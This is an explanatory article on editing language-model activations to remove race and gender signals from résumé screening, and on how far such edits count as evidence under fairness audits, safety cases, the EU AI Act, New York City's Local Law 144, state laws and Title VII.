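# Internal debiasing of AI models as evidence in fairness audits and safety cases

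## Internal debiasing, fairness audits and safety cases: the basics

Internal debiasing is a way of making a language model's decisions depend less on a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race or gender that the law restricts using in decisions. Engineers change the numbers the model computes between reading its input and giving its answer, and leave the prompt and training data unchanged. Employers already use language models to sort job applicants, and an employer that has edited its model this way may present the edit to an auditor or regulator as evidence that the system is fair.

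Interest in internal debiasing comes partly from the weakness of the obvious alternative, which is to tell the model not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions on several models that were screening résumés. The instructions worked when the prompts were simple. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over White candidates and women over men. In the four models whose internals they could edit, editing them reduced the difference to below 2.5 points.

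### Activations, attribute directions and probes

A language model splits text into words or pieces of words and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and word position, it computes an activation, a vector (list of numbers) that usually has thousands of entries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the main channel through the model as a running sum: the activation after a given layer equals the initial encoding of the word plus everything the layers so far have added. A change at one layer therefore reaches all the later ones. But later layers can also add back what an edit removed, if they can recompute it from other word positions or from parts of the activation that the edit left unchanged. Karvonen and Marks apply their edit at every layer and word position, which makes it harder for later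 layers to restore what was removed.

A vector is also a point in a space, and models seem to represent at least some concepts as directions in that space. To find an attribute direction, engineers run the model on inputs from two groups, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The result is an arrow from the centre of one group to the centre of the other. Karvonen and Marks computed theirs from short synthetic decision scenarios that signal a person's race or gender, then rescaled the arrow to length one.

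The direction depends on the inputs used to find it. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, prefer pairs of inputs that come from the same example and differ only in the concept of interest. Without such pairs, the direction also reflects whatever else separates the two sets. If the women's résumés in the sample are longer, for example, the "gender direction" will partly be a length direction. Barez and colleagues point out that even a well-made direction may be only one of several places where the model encodes the attribute.

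A probe is a small classifier that engineers train to predict the attribute from activations. Often it is just a weighted sum of the activation's entries, turned into a probability. If it predicts the attribute much better than chance on résumés it was not trained on, the activations contain that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether the model uses the information. The probe's score cannot answer this, because engineers train the probe separately after the model is finished, and an activation may hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A flexible probe can also memorise its training examples. One check that Belinkov describes is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original score mostly reflects the probe rather than the activations.

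### Three edits on one vector

In a simple example, an activation has only two entries, v = (5, 4), and the attribute direction is u = (1, 0). The first entry is the component along the attribute direction, and the second stands for everything else in the résumé. The average activations of the two groups have components 5 and 1 along u.

*Activation steering* adds a multiple of the direction. Steering by −1.5u gives (5 − 1.5, 4) = (3.5, 4).

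*Removal* subtracts the whole component along the direction: v − (v·u)u, where v·u = 5. The result is (0, 4).

*Affine concept editing* sets the component to a fixed neutral value. Karvonen and Marks use the midpoint between the group means, which here is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The edited vector is v − (v·u − 3)u = (3, 4).

The differences show up better with a second résumé from the other group, identical in everything except its component along u:

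| Edit | (5, 4) becomes | (1, 4) becomes | Distance left between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering by −1.5u | (3.5, 4) | (−0.5, 4) | 4 |
| Removal | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Affine concept editing | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 0 |

Steering shifts the representations of both résumés by the same amount, so the distance between them stays the same. It may still narrow the gap in decisions, because later layers can respond unevenly to the shift, but it removes no information. The other two edits give every input the same component along u, so a probe that reads only along u can't distinguish the inputs after either edit.

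Removal and affine editing pass different values to the later layers. Removal sets the component to zero, which is outside the range from 1 to 5 where the toy activations normally fall, while affine editing sets it to 3, which is inside that range. The difference can matter in practice. In preliminary tests by Karvonen and Marks, setting the component to zero worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers.

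Removal is the simplest attempt at concept erasure, which means transforming activations so that an attribute can no longer be predicted from them. It succeeds completely in the toy example because the second entry has nothing to do with the attribute. In real activations, what remains after removal is rarely so unrelated to the attribute, so researchers state the result of an erasure in terms of guardedness. An attribute is guarded against a class of predictors, such as all linear ones, if no predictor in that class can recover it better than by guessing. How much a method guarantees is a mathematical question, and it depends heavily on the class of predictors.

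### The employer's filing, and two ways to count

An employer might screen résumés with an open-weight language model, whose published weights let others run and modify it. The model would be given a résumé and a description of the company, and would answer Yes or No on whether to interview the applicant. The employer's engineers could compute a race direction and a gender direction and apply affine concept editing to both. The employer could then file the edit as evidence that its screening is fair. Karvonen and Marks did something close to this, without the filing, using 111 real résumés of information-technology workers.

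One number in the filing will probably be a matched-pair gap, the difference in the rate of favourable decisions between inputs that are identical except for the signal of group membership. Suppose the employer makes two copies of each of 100 résumés, one with a name that suggests a White candidate and one with a name that suggests a Black candidate. The model outputs Yes for 46 of the first set and 52 of the second, a gap of 6 percentage points. This is a net figure, so it could mean that 6 résumés changed outcome with the name, or that 16 changed in one direction and 10 in the other. If 10 changed in each direction, the gap would be zero even though the name had decided 20 outcomes, so the number of changed decisions is also worth asking for.

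The impact ratio is one group's selection rate among real applicants divided by that of the most-selected group. If a system selects 80 of 200 men (40%) and 45 of 150 women (30%), the women's impact ratio is 30/40 = 0.75. The men and women sent different résumés, not the same résumés with the names swapped, so the ratio reflects every difference between them. A system can therefore have a matched-pair gap of zero and an impact ratio of 0.75.

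### Audits and assurance cases

A fairness audit examines how a system's decisions affect different groups and compares the results with a stated standard. The employer's own staff or an outside firm it hires may carry out the audit. Its readers are the managers who decide whether to keep the system and, depending on the law, regulators, courts or the public. For much of the work, an auditor needs only the system's outputs and can submit résumés and count the answers. Checking an internal edit also requires access to the model's weights and activations, known as white-box access. Barez and colleagues note that deployed systems often do not allow this. White-box access is at least feasible with an open-weight model, though the auditor still has to establish that the edited copy is the one the employer runs.

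An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property. A safety case is an assurance case for safety, and the nuclear power and aviation industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process, in which the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and decision-makers such as a board of directors or a regulator read it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. The paper addresses catastrophic risk from the most capable AI systems, but the same kind of argument can be applied to fairness without much difficulty.

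A safety case differs from a file of test results because its writer has to explain why the results are enough. Buhl and colleagues also require the conclusion to be about outcomes. "Our engineers edited the race direction at every layer" describes a process, so it can be evidence in a case but not its conclusion. Critics say that an adequate safety case is very hard to write or review, and that a bad one gives false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

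### Three claims in one filing

The employer's filing may well contain a sentence like "we have removed race and gender from the model". A reader could take that to mean any of these:

1. The attribute cannot be read from the activations.
2. The attribute does not influence decisions.
3. The outcomes are fair.

A fairness audit needs evidence beyond proof that internal debiasing worked, and a safety case needs further evidence beyond the audit.

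Showing that a probe cannot read an attribute from a model's activations does not show that the attribute has no influence on the model's decisions, because the rest of the model may be able to read what the probe cannot. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, give an example with four clusters of points, one in each quarter of a plane, arranged so that a linear predictor of the group does no better than guessing. A classifier that outputs which quarter a point is in nevertheless reveals the group completely. They also prove that when the attribute and the decision each take two values, and under some restrictions on the predictors, the decision cannot reveal an attribute that was unreadable. This theorem applies to a linear classifier that reads the edited activations directly, so it does not cover a yes/no screen run by a language model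 edited in its middle layers, where many nonlinear layers follow the edit.

A probe tested on everyone at once can also miss information that is still detectable within a subgroup. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased the linear signal of whether a patient had a chest tube from an image model's embeddings (output vectors) of chest X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable. In the employer's case, gender might similarly be undetectable across all applicants but detectable among the well-qualified ones, where it could do the most damage. They add that a linear probe will score at chance by construction if it is fitted to the same data as the erasure, so that score is not evidence about new data.

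If no predictor of any kind can read the attribute from the edited activations, and every route from the résumé to the decision passes through them, then the attribute can't influence the decision, because nothing computed from those activations alone could carry it. These are strong premises, and a filing that relies on them should say so. An attribute can also remain readable without influencing the decision, since a probe that still finds gender after the edit may have found information that the model never uses.

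Showing that a protected attribute does not influence a model's decisions also does not show that the outcomes are fair. Suppose the model marks down career breaks, and women who apply are more likely than men to have had one. Swapping the name on a résumé changes nothing, so the matched-pair gap is zero, but women still get fewer interviews. *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework (2019)* notes that ignoring the protected attribute is not enough, because other attributes often correlate with it.

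Whether the career-break result is unfair depends on the definition of fairness, which people disagree about. *Provably Fair Representations (2017)* contrasts group fairness, which looks for equal outcomes between groups, with individual fairness, which looks for equal treatment of similar people, and notes that the two can conflict. Someone who wants only equal treatment, and who thinks career breaks are legitimate to consider, could accept a convincing demonstration of no influence as settling the question, but someone who wants equal selection rates could not. *Impossibility results for fair representations (2021)* proves that no representation of the data guarantees equal selection rates for every classifier and every population, so an edit that equalizes the rates in this year's applicant pool may not do so in next year's.

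Experiments have not settled whether reducing bias in a model's representations also reduces bias in its results. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making (2025)* reviews earlier work on this question and finds the evidence mixed. Early studies, mostly on simple word vectors, reported weak or inconsistent effects, while some later studies on language models reported stronger associations.

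### Tested behaviour and disposition

All the counts above come from inputs that somebody chose to test. A disposition is what the model would do across all the inputs it might meet, most of which nobody will ever test. Two models can agree on every test and still compute their answers differently, as Barez and colleagues stress, and one may rely on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

In the résumé experiment, Mistral Small 24B showed a racial gap of about 2 points with bare prompts and 11 points when the prompt described the company. The weights were the same in both tests, so the model was already disposed to respond to the names when given that description, but the bare prompts did not reveal this.

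An internal edit acts on every input, including the untested ones. Karvonen and Marks argue that there are too many combinations of prompts, companies and candidates to test, so it is better to change something inside the model that is common to all of them. Their results give this some support, since directions computed from the synthetic scenarios also reduced the bias when the only clue to race was the college on the résumé. But the evidence that a direction captures the attribute on new inputs still comes from tests, and Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

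The distinction also matters for a model that nobody has edited. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals (2026)* reports fair decisions on pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names. When the researchers steered the activations of White-associated prompts towards those of Black-associated ones, decisions changed. The model therefore held racial information that could affect a decision, although the ordinary test showed no effect. Steering is an artificial intervention, and it is unclear whether any normal application would produce the same shift.

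If the employer's engineers adjusted the edit until the gap closed on their 100 test résumés, they have changed the model's outputs on those résumés. To argue that they also changed its disposition, they need results on résumés and prompts they didn't use when adjusting the edit.

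## What the law and the audit ask to be shown

An employer that submits an internal edit as evidence has to connect it to a legal duty, and almost none of these duties mention a model's internals. Hiring laws mostly concern who gets selected, why, and what the employer did to prevent discrimination. The same edit can therefore be useful evidence in one jurisdiction and nearly irrelevant in another.

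### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, for example by rejecting an application because the name on it sounds Black. The plaintiff normally has to prove intent. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group, without enough justification, even if no one intended it. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which concerned a company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, in 1991.

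In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

EU law has a similar pair of concepts, direct and indirect discrimination. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, explains that direct discrimination does not require intent, and that an employer can justify indirect discrimination by a legitimate aim and appropriate means. The difference over intent matters when a language model marks down an applicant because of her name and nobody at the company wanted it to. An American court has to work out whose intent counts, an unsettled question, whereas under EU law the applicant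 does not have to show intent.

The matched-pair gap is mainly evidence about treatment, and the impact ratio mainly about impact. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and the model selects everyone who holds a certain professional certificate. That includes 40 people from group A and 28 from group B. Swapping the names on the résumés changes no decisions, so the matched-pair gap is 0, but the impact ratio is 28/40 = 0.70.

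Removing race from the activations changes nothing in this example, because the model was using the certificate. An edit can even lower the ratio. Suppose the original model also selected six people from group B who had no certificate, because it favoured the names in that group. An edit that removes the preference also removes those six selections:

| Model | Selected from A | Selected from B | Do names change decisions? | Impact ratio |
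|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the certificate | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 | No | 0.70 |
| The same model after the edit | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 | No | 0.70 |
| Also favours group B's names | 40 of 100 | 34 of 100 | Yes | 0.85 |
| The same model after the edit | 40 of 100 | 28 of 100 | No | 0.70 |

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, set a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) generally indicates adverse impact. By that rule, the model that favours some names passes and the corrected model fails.

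The four-fifths rule does not decide a case, though. Courts consider statistical significance as well, and with 100 applicants in each group, the difference between 40 and 28 falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. The employer could also show that the job requires the certificate.

The edit could raise the ratio if the engineers had computed the race direction without matched pairs and the direction had also captured the certificate. But the edit would then also remove information about a qualification, and a filing that described it as removing only race would be wrong.

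The main regimes differ in what they are concerned with:

| Regime | Main concern | What evidence of an internal edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Process, including tests of outcomes | Support the technical file |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Outcomes | Nothing, unless the edit changes who gets selected |
| California | Intent and outcomes, with process as evidence | Support a defence |
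| Illinois | Outcomes | Support a defence if the effects changed |
| Texas | Intent | Support a defence, or sometimes a claim |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | Process | Support a claim of reasonable care, if that duty applies |
| Title VII | Intent or outcomes, depending on the claim | Support either side |

An edit would not satisfy any of these regimes by itself.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes recruitment as a high-risk use of AI. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organization that develops a system or has it developed and then puts it into service. An employer that builds a résumé screen from an open-weight model for its own use is probably both the provider and the deployer (the organization that uses the system).

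These duties are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly. These uses include employment and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in certain regulated products, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

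A private employer's system already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. No court or regulator has decided whether adding an activation edit counts as a significant change. If it does, an employer that edits an old model in 2028 to make it fairer would bring the whole system under the rules, and could avoid this by leaving the bias in place.

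#### Data, accuracy and robustness

Article 10 contains the main duties on bias (European Commission, *Article 10*, consolidated text). Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, harm health or safety, or damage fundamental rights. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

An activation edit does not change that data. A provider could still argue that the edit is a mitigation measure, because it prevents a bias the model learned from its data from affecting decisions. The new Article 4a somewhat supports this argument, since it covers bias correction "in relation to high-risk AI systems". The counterargument is that Article 10 is about how providers manage data sets, so a provider that never examined its data has not complied just because it later corrected the model.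 The second reading seems closer to the text, but no court or regulator has ruled on the question. A cautious provider would file its examination of the data and present the edit as an additional measure.

It is also unclear how an employer could examine the original training data of a model it downloaded, since developers often publish the weights without the data. But the employer controls the inputs it used to compute the direction and test the edit. Article 10 requires data sets to reflect the geographical setting in which the system will operate, as far as the system's purpose requires. A race direction computed from typically Black and White American names may do little for applicants with Turkish or Romani names in Germany, so an assessor should ask for tests with the groups who actually apply.

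Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. For systems that keep learning after release, it also covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later decisions. Evidence that an edit removed race does not establish compliance with any of these requirements, so the provider also needs to show that the edited model still judges qualifications accurately and that the correction survives changes in the inputs. The Act sets no numerical threshold for a résumé screen to meet. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

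Meding points out that the EU AI Act does not define "bias". Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise its lack of quantified fairness metrics in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* and argue that this creates a liability risk. Providers therefore have to choose a measure and defend the choice. A provider that reports only a matched-pair gap should explain why it left out the impact ratio, especially since EU law prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination.

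#### The technical file

The edit fits most naturally into the technical documentation, which has to demonstrate that the system complies. The list of contents in the European Commission's *Annex IV* has several places for it:

- Point 2(a) covers how the provider used or modified a pre-trained model, so the edit itself belongs there.
- Point 2(b) covers the system's general logic, the main design choices with their assumptions, and any trade-offs. The choice of neutral value belongs there, as does any accuracy the provider gave up.
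- Point 2(g) covers test methods, measures of potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.
- Point 3 covers accuracy for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used.
- Point 6 covers changes over the system's life, including later adjustments to the edit.

Describing the edit is easier than explaining how the model reaches its decisions. The provider can state exactly which direction it used, at which layers, and what value it set. An account of the model's reasoning is less dependable. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found that Annex IV statements derived from one small model's internal circuits often changed when a different, equally defensible analysis was used. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write that the field has no standardized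 system for auditing experiments on model internals. So an assessor can check the description of an edit against the code, but has no agreed standard for judging a wider claim about how the edit changed the model's reasoning.

For hiring systems, the Act lets providers assess their own conformity, so a system may go into use without an outside body reviewing the file. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible or independent. Under the amended Article 77, however, public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the Act) when they need it for their work. A sentence like "we have removed race from the model" could then come up in a discrimination case.

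#### Using sensitive data to correct bias

Computing a race direction from real applicants' data can mean processing data about their ethnic origin. EU data protection law treats this as special category data, which organizations may process only on limited grounds. Data about sex is not in that category, so computing a gender direction raises fewer legal difficulties.

The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It gives the same permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems, but does not require them to look for bias. Article 4a is in a part of the Act that already applies, so employers can use it before the high-risk duties begin.

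The permission has conditions, and some of them limit what an auditor will be able to check later. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. This may be difficult to show for constructing the edit, since Karvonen and Marks computed working directions from synthetic scenarios, but easier for testing, because the selection rates of real applicants cannot be measured on synthetic ones.

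The provider must also not give other parties access to the data, and must delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Read literally, these rules would prevent an outside auditor from rerunning the provider's tests on the same applicants. The auditor would have to rely on the test reports, the edit itself, and the provider's record of why it needed the data. A provider that expects an audit could let the auditor watch the tests or specify them in advance. No regulator has yet explained how to check a year later that the correction still works if the data has been deleted.

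### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144 comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a particular number. Guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, says employers may not use an automated employment decision tool unless they ensure that a bias audit has been done and give the required notices. DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144* describes an annual audit in which an independent auditor calculates impact ratios and the employer publishes them on its website.

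The city's rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, calls the audits disparate-impact studies because they measure only that kind of bias, and only for race and gender. The audits do not compare matched pairs. The employer with the certificate rule would report a ratio of 0.70 both before and after its edit.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish 0.70 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws would still apply, and a plaintiff could use the published figure as a starting point. Evidence that the job requires the certificate will help the employer explain the figure more than evidence about activations will.

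The combined categories can reveal gaps that an edit's own tests miss. Engineers who compute one direction for race and another for gender may test each separately and find no remaining gap, but there could still be one for Black women. The city's audit has to report Black women's selection rate if the data include enough of them.

An assessor should also check which version of the model the published audit describes. An employer could complete its audit in January using past selections, edit the model in March, and still display the January figures in the autumn. The yearly schedule would not reveal the mismatch. An audit of an edited model could also stay online after the employer has switched the edit off.

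Enforcement has been the law's weakest point so far. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for public bias audits up to early November 2024 and found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They located audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The other 98% did not necessarily break the law, because many may not have used a tool the law covers to hire in the city. But there are still few published audits to compare a new one with.

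DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). An employer therefore can't assume that its audit is adequate because the city has never contacted it.

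### The states

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, has come closest to explaining how to weigh evidence of debiasing. Its regulations on automated decisions, in effect since 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated systems, covering both disparate treatment and disparate impact. They make anti-bias testing and similar efforts, or the lack of them, relevant to a claim or a defence. The factors to be weighed include the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the effort, its results, and the employer's response to those results.

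An internal edit probably counts as a "similar proactive effort", although no court has yet applied the phrase to one. An assessor can also use the factors as a reasonable set of questions. If the employer tested 100 résumés once, on an earlier version of the model, the evidence is weak on scope and recency even if the gap was zero. If the tests found an impact ratio of 0.70 and the employer only removed race from the activations, a plaintiff can argue that the employer responded to the wrong problem. The rules do not make testing a safe harbour, so even a very good testing programme would not automatically defeat a claim.

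An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of subjecting people to discrimination in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions. It also requires employers to tell people that they are using AI. Because the law is about effects, an edit to the model matters only as an explanation of why the effects changed. Courts have not yet settled whether an employer can defend a disparity under the new provision by showing business necessity.

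Illinois also prohibits using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected classes. An edit built from names may not prevent this, since a model may respond to an address through other parts of its activations. The employer would need to vary the addresses on otherwise identical résumés and count how many decisions change.

Texas took nearly the opposite approach. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, also in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove that intent. The 0.70 ratio would therefore not establish a violation, and the employer could present its edit as evidence that it was trying to prevent discrimination. But engineers can use the same technique to push decisions towards a group they prefer, and a record of doing so would be strong evidence of intent against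 the employer. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would require developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defines to include both unlawful treatment and unlawful impact. Deployers would also need a risk-management programme and regular impact assessments. The legislature postponed the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026, and proposals to replace the Act with narrower duties continued into 2026. An assessor should check the current statute before treating the 2024 text as the law in force.

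If Colorado's duty of reasonable care applies, a well-tested debiasing edit would be useful evidence of that care. If Colorado instead requires mainly notices, explanations and human review, evidence about a model's activations would have little bearing on compliance.

### The federal retreat

The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to deprioritize enforcing it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges by the end of September. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact regulations for recipients of federal funding.

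An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue under the disparate-impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, with or without agency support. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about a large vendor's screening software, a federal court in California let disparate-impact claims proceed in 2024, and in 2025 it let the age claims proceed on behalf of a group of applicants. Employers that ignore their impact ratios because the EEOC has lost interest are still taking a risk.

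The retreat applies to disparate impact, not to disparate treatment. The same administration has encouraged claims that diversity programmes discriminate against White or male workers, and in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not face a higher burden of proof. Employers therefore have more reason to worry that debiasing a model is itself discriminatory.

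### Is an edit built from race labels race-conscious treatment?

Engineers have to label inputs by race to compute a race direction. They then change the model because of what they learned from those labels. There are good arguments for calling the result neutral and for calling it race-conscious.

The argument for neutrality is that affine concept editing applies the same formula to every résumé and does not need to know the applicant's race. The race labels used to derive the formula may come from synthetic scenarios, in which case nobody has classified a real applicant. On this view, the edit is like covering the names on résumés before a human reads them. An employer might adopt that policy because it knows about racial bias, but the policy still treats everyone alike.

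*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives this view some support. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of racial disparities in the scores. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that the city could justify it only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court added that Title VII allows employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. An edit that engineers finish before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than throwing out its results.

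The opposing argument starts from the fact that engineers chose that direction, out of thousands of possible ones, because it separates racial groups. The edit also moves the groups differently, lowering one group's component along the direction and raising the other's. Someone who loses an interview as a result can say the employer lowered their score because of a racial signal. The plaintiff need not be White, since in the models that Karvonen and Marks tested, the edit would have taken an advantage away from Black candidates and women.

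Since 1991, Title VII has also prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, or otherwise altering their results, on the basis of race or sex. Congress had in mind practices such as ranking applicants only against others of their own race. A plaintiff could argue that a language model's assessment is an employment-related test and that the edit alters its result. The employer would answer that the edit altered no result, because the test only ever produced the edited output.

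The argument for neutrality seems stronger for an edit that only stops the model from responding to race, but its strength depends on how the edit was chosen and applied. The employer's position is strongest if it fixed the edit before use, applied the same formula to everyone, and aimed for a matched-pair gap of zero. Its position is weaker if the engineers kept adjusting the model until the impact ratio reached 0.80. In the certificate example, they could do this only by reducing the weight the model gives the certificate or by favouring group B in some other way, and their own records would show that they did it to change the racial balance. A correction that uses each applicant's actual race to decide how far to shift the score would be the hardest to defend. No court has ruled on any of these versions.

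EU law is more permissive about the first step, since Article 4a expressly allows some uses of sensitive data for bias correction. Under the regulation's recitals, detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest. But permission to process the data does not make the resulting decisions lawful. Someone who lost an interview because of the edit could still claim direct discrimination, regardless of intent.

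### Internal debiasing as a less discriminatory alternative

An edit can also matter when the employer never used one. In the last stage of a disparate-impact claim, the plaintiff can propose a less discriminatory alternative. Internal debiasing might be a cheap one, because an employer that runs an open-weight model can add an edit without retraining the model or changing the job requirements.

Suppose a model selects the 40 certificate holders in group A and the 28 in group B, plus six people in group A who have no certificate, because it favours that group's names. The impact ratio is 28/46, or about 0.61. An edit that removes the preference raises it to 28/40 = 0.70 without harming any legitimate interest of the employer. The plaintiff has a good argument that the employer should have adopted the edit, even though the new ratio is still below four-fifths. The remaining disparity comes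 from the certificate requirement, so reducing it further would take a different alternative, such as a work-sample test.

If the model had used only the certificate from the start, the edit would not reduce the disparity, so it would not be an alternative in the legal sense. The plaintiff therefore has to show that the edit changes who is selected without seriously reducing how well the model picks qualified people. A low probe score would not be enough. If the edit also weakened the model's use of the certificate, the outcome of the dispute would depend on how much the job requires one.

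Looking for such edits can help an employer's defense, but it also carries legal risk. A documented search supports the employer's claim that it took discrimination seriously, particularly in California. But if its engineers found an edit that reduced the disparity with little downside and its managers chose not to use it, the plaintiff may obtain the test results and use them to show that the employer refused an alternative. EU law creates a similar risk. An employer defending indirect discrimination has to show that its means were necessary, which is harder if it knew of an equally effective option that affected the disadvantaged group less.

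No American court has decided whether an activation edit qualifies as an alternative employment practice. The law is also unclear for an employer that rents a closed model from a vendor and cannot access its activations. The employer could argue that it never refused the edit because it could not make it. The plaintiff could answer that the employer could have asked the vendor or chosen a different model.

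## What an erasure method proves about the attribute

An employer that has used concept erasure may file a theorem along with its test results. The theorem is probably correct, but it covers only certain predictors, one measure of success, one set of people and certain activations. Its value to an assessor depends on these details, which a summary like "provably removes gender" leaves out.

### Nullspace projection and early failures

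In iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, engineers train a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then remove the component of every activation along the classifier's weight vector, so that this classifier gives everyone the same score. They train a new classifier on what remains, which may find a different direction, and repeat until a new classifier does no better than guessing. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) classes it among the methods that do not protect against nonlinear predictors. Even for linear predictors, the method stops on a test result, which does not prove that no linear classifier could recover the attribute.

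Researchers already knew that an attribute can survive this kind of test. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) studied adversarial training, in which engineers train a model to make a built-in classifier fail at predicting the attribute. The built-in classifier ended up near chance, but a new classifier trained afterwards could still recover the attribute. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) similarly found that words with the same gender stereotype still clustered together after engineers had debiased the word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) made the problem precise with the four-cluster example in their work on log-linear guardedness.

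### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) replaces the trial and error with a formula, called least-squares concept erasure. It starts from a definition of linear guardedness. An attribute is linearly guarded if no predictor of the form b + Wx has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, under any convex loss function. A loss function penalizes wrong predictions, and it is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. Squared error and the usual loss for training classifiers are both convex.

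Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of a person's group does better than a constant prediction. It holds exactly when the groups have the same mean activation. To see why equal means are enough, take any linear predictor and replace each person's activation with their group's mean. The prediction at the mean is the average of the group's predictions, so for a convex loss the replacement cannot increase the expected loss. If the groups have the same mean, everyone now gets the same prediction, so the original predictor did no better than a constant. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear predictor can use the difference to do better than a constant.

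Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance with the attribute. Let Z be 1 for a fraction p of people and 0 for the rest, and let the group means be m₁ and m₀. Then

Cov(X, Z) = E[XZ] − E[X]E[Z] = p·m₁ − p(p·m₁ + (1 − p)m₀) = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

An assessor with white-box access can therefore check the condition by computing two averages and comparing them.

Many edits make the groups' mean activations equal. Setting the component along the difference in means to the same value for every input is enough. Affine concept editing does this, so it has the same linear guarantee as LEACE, but only for the people or scenarios whose activations the engineers averaged. If they used synthetic scenarios, the guarantee does not cover real applicants.

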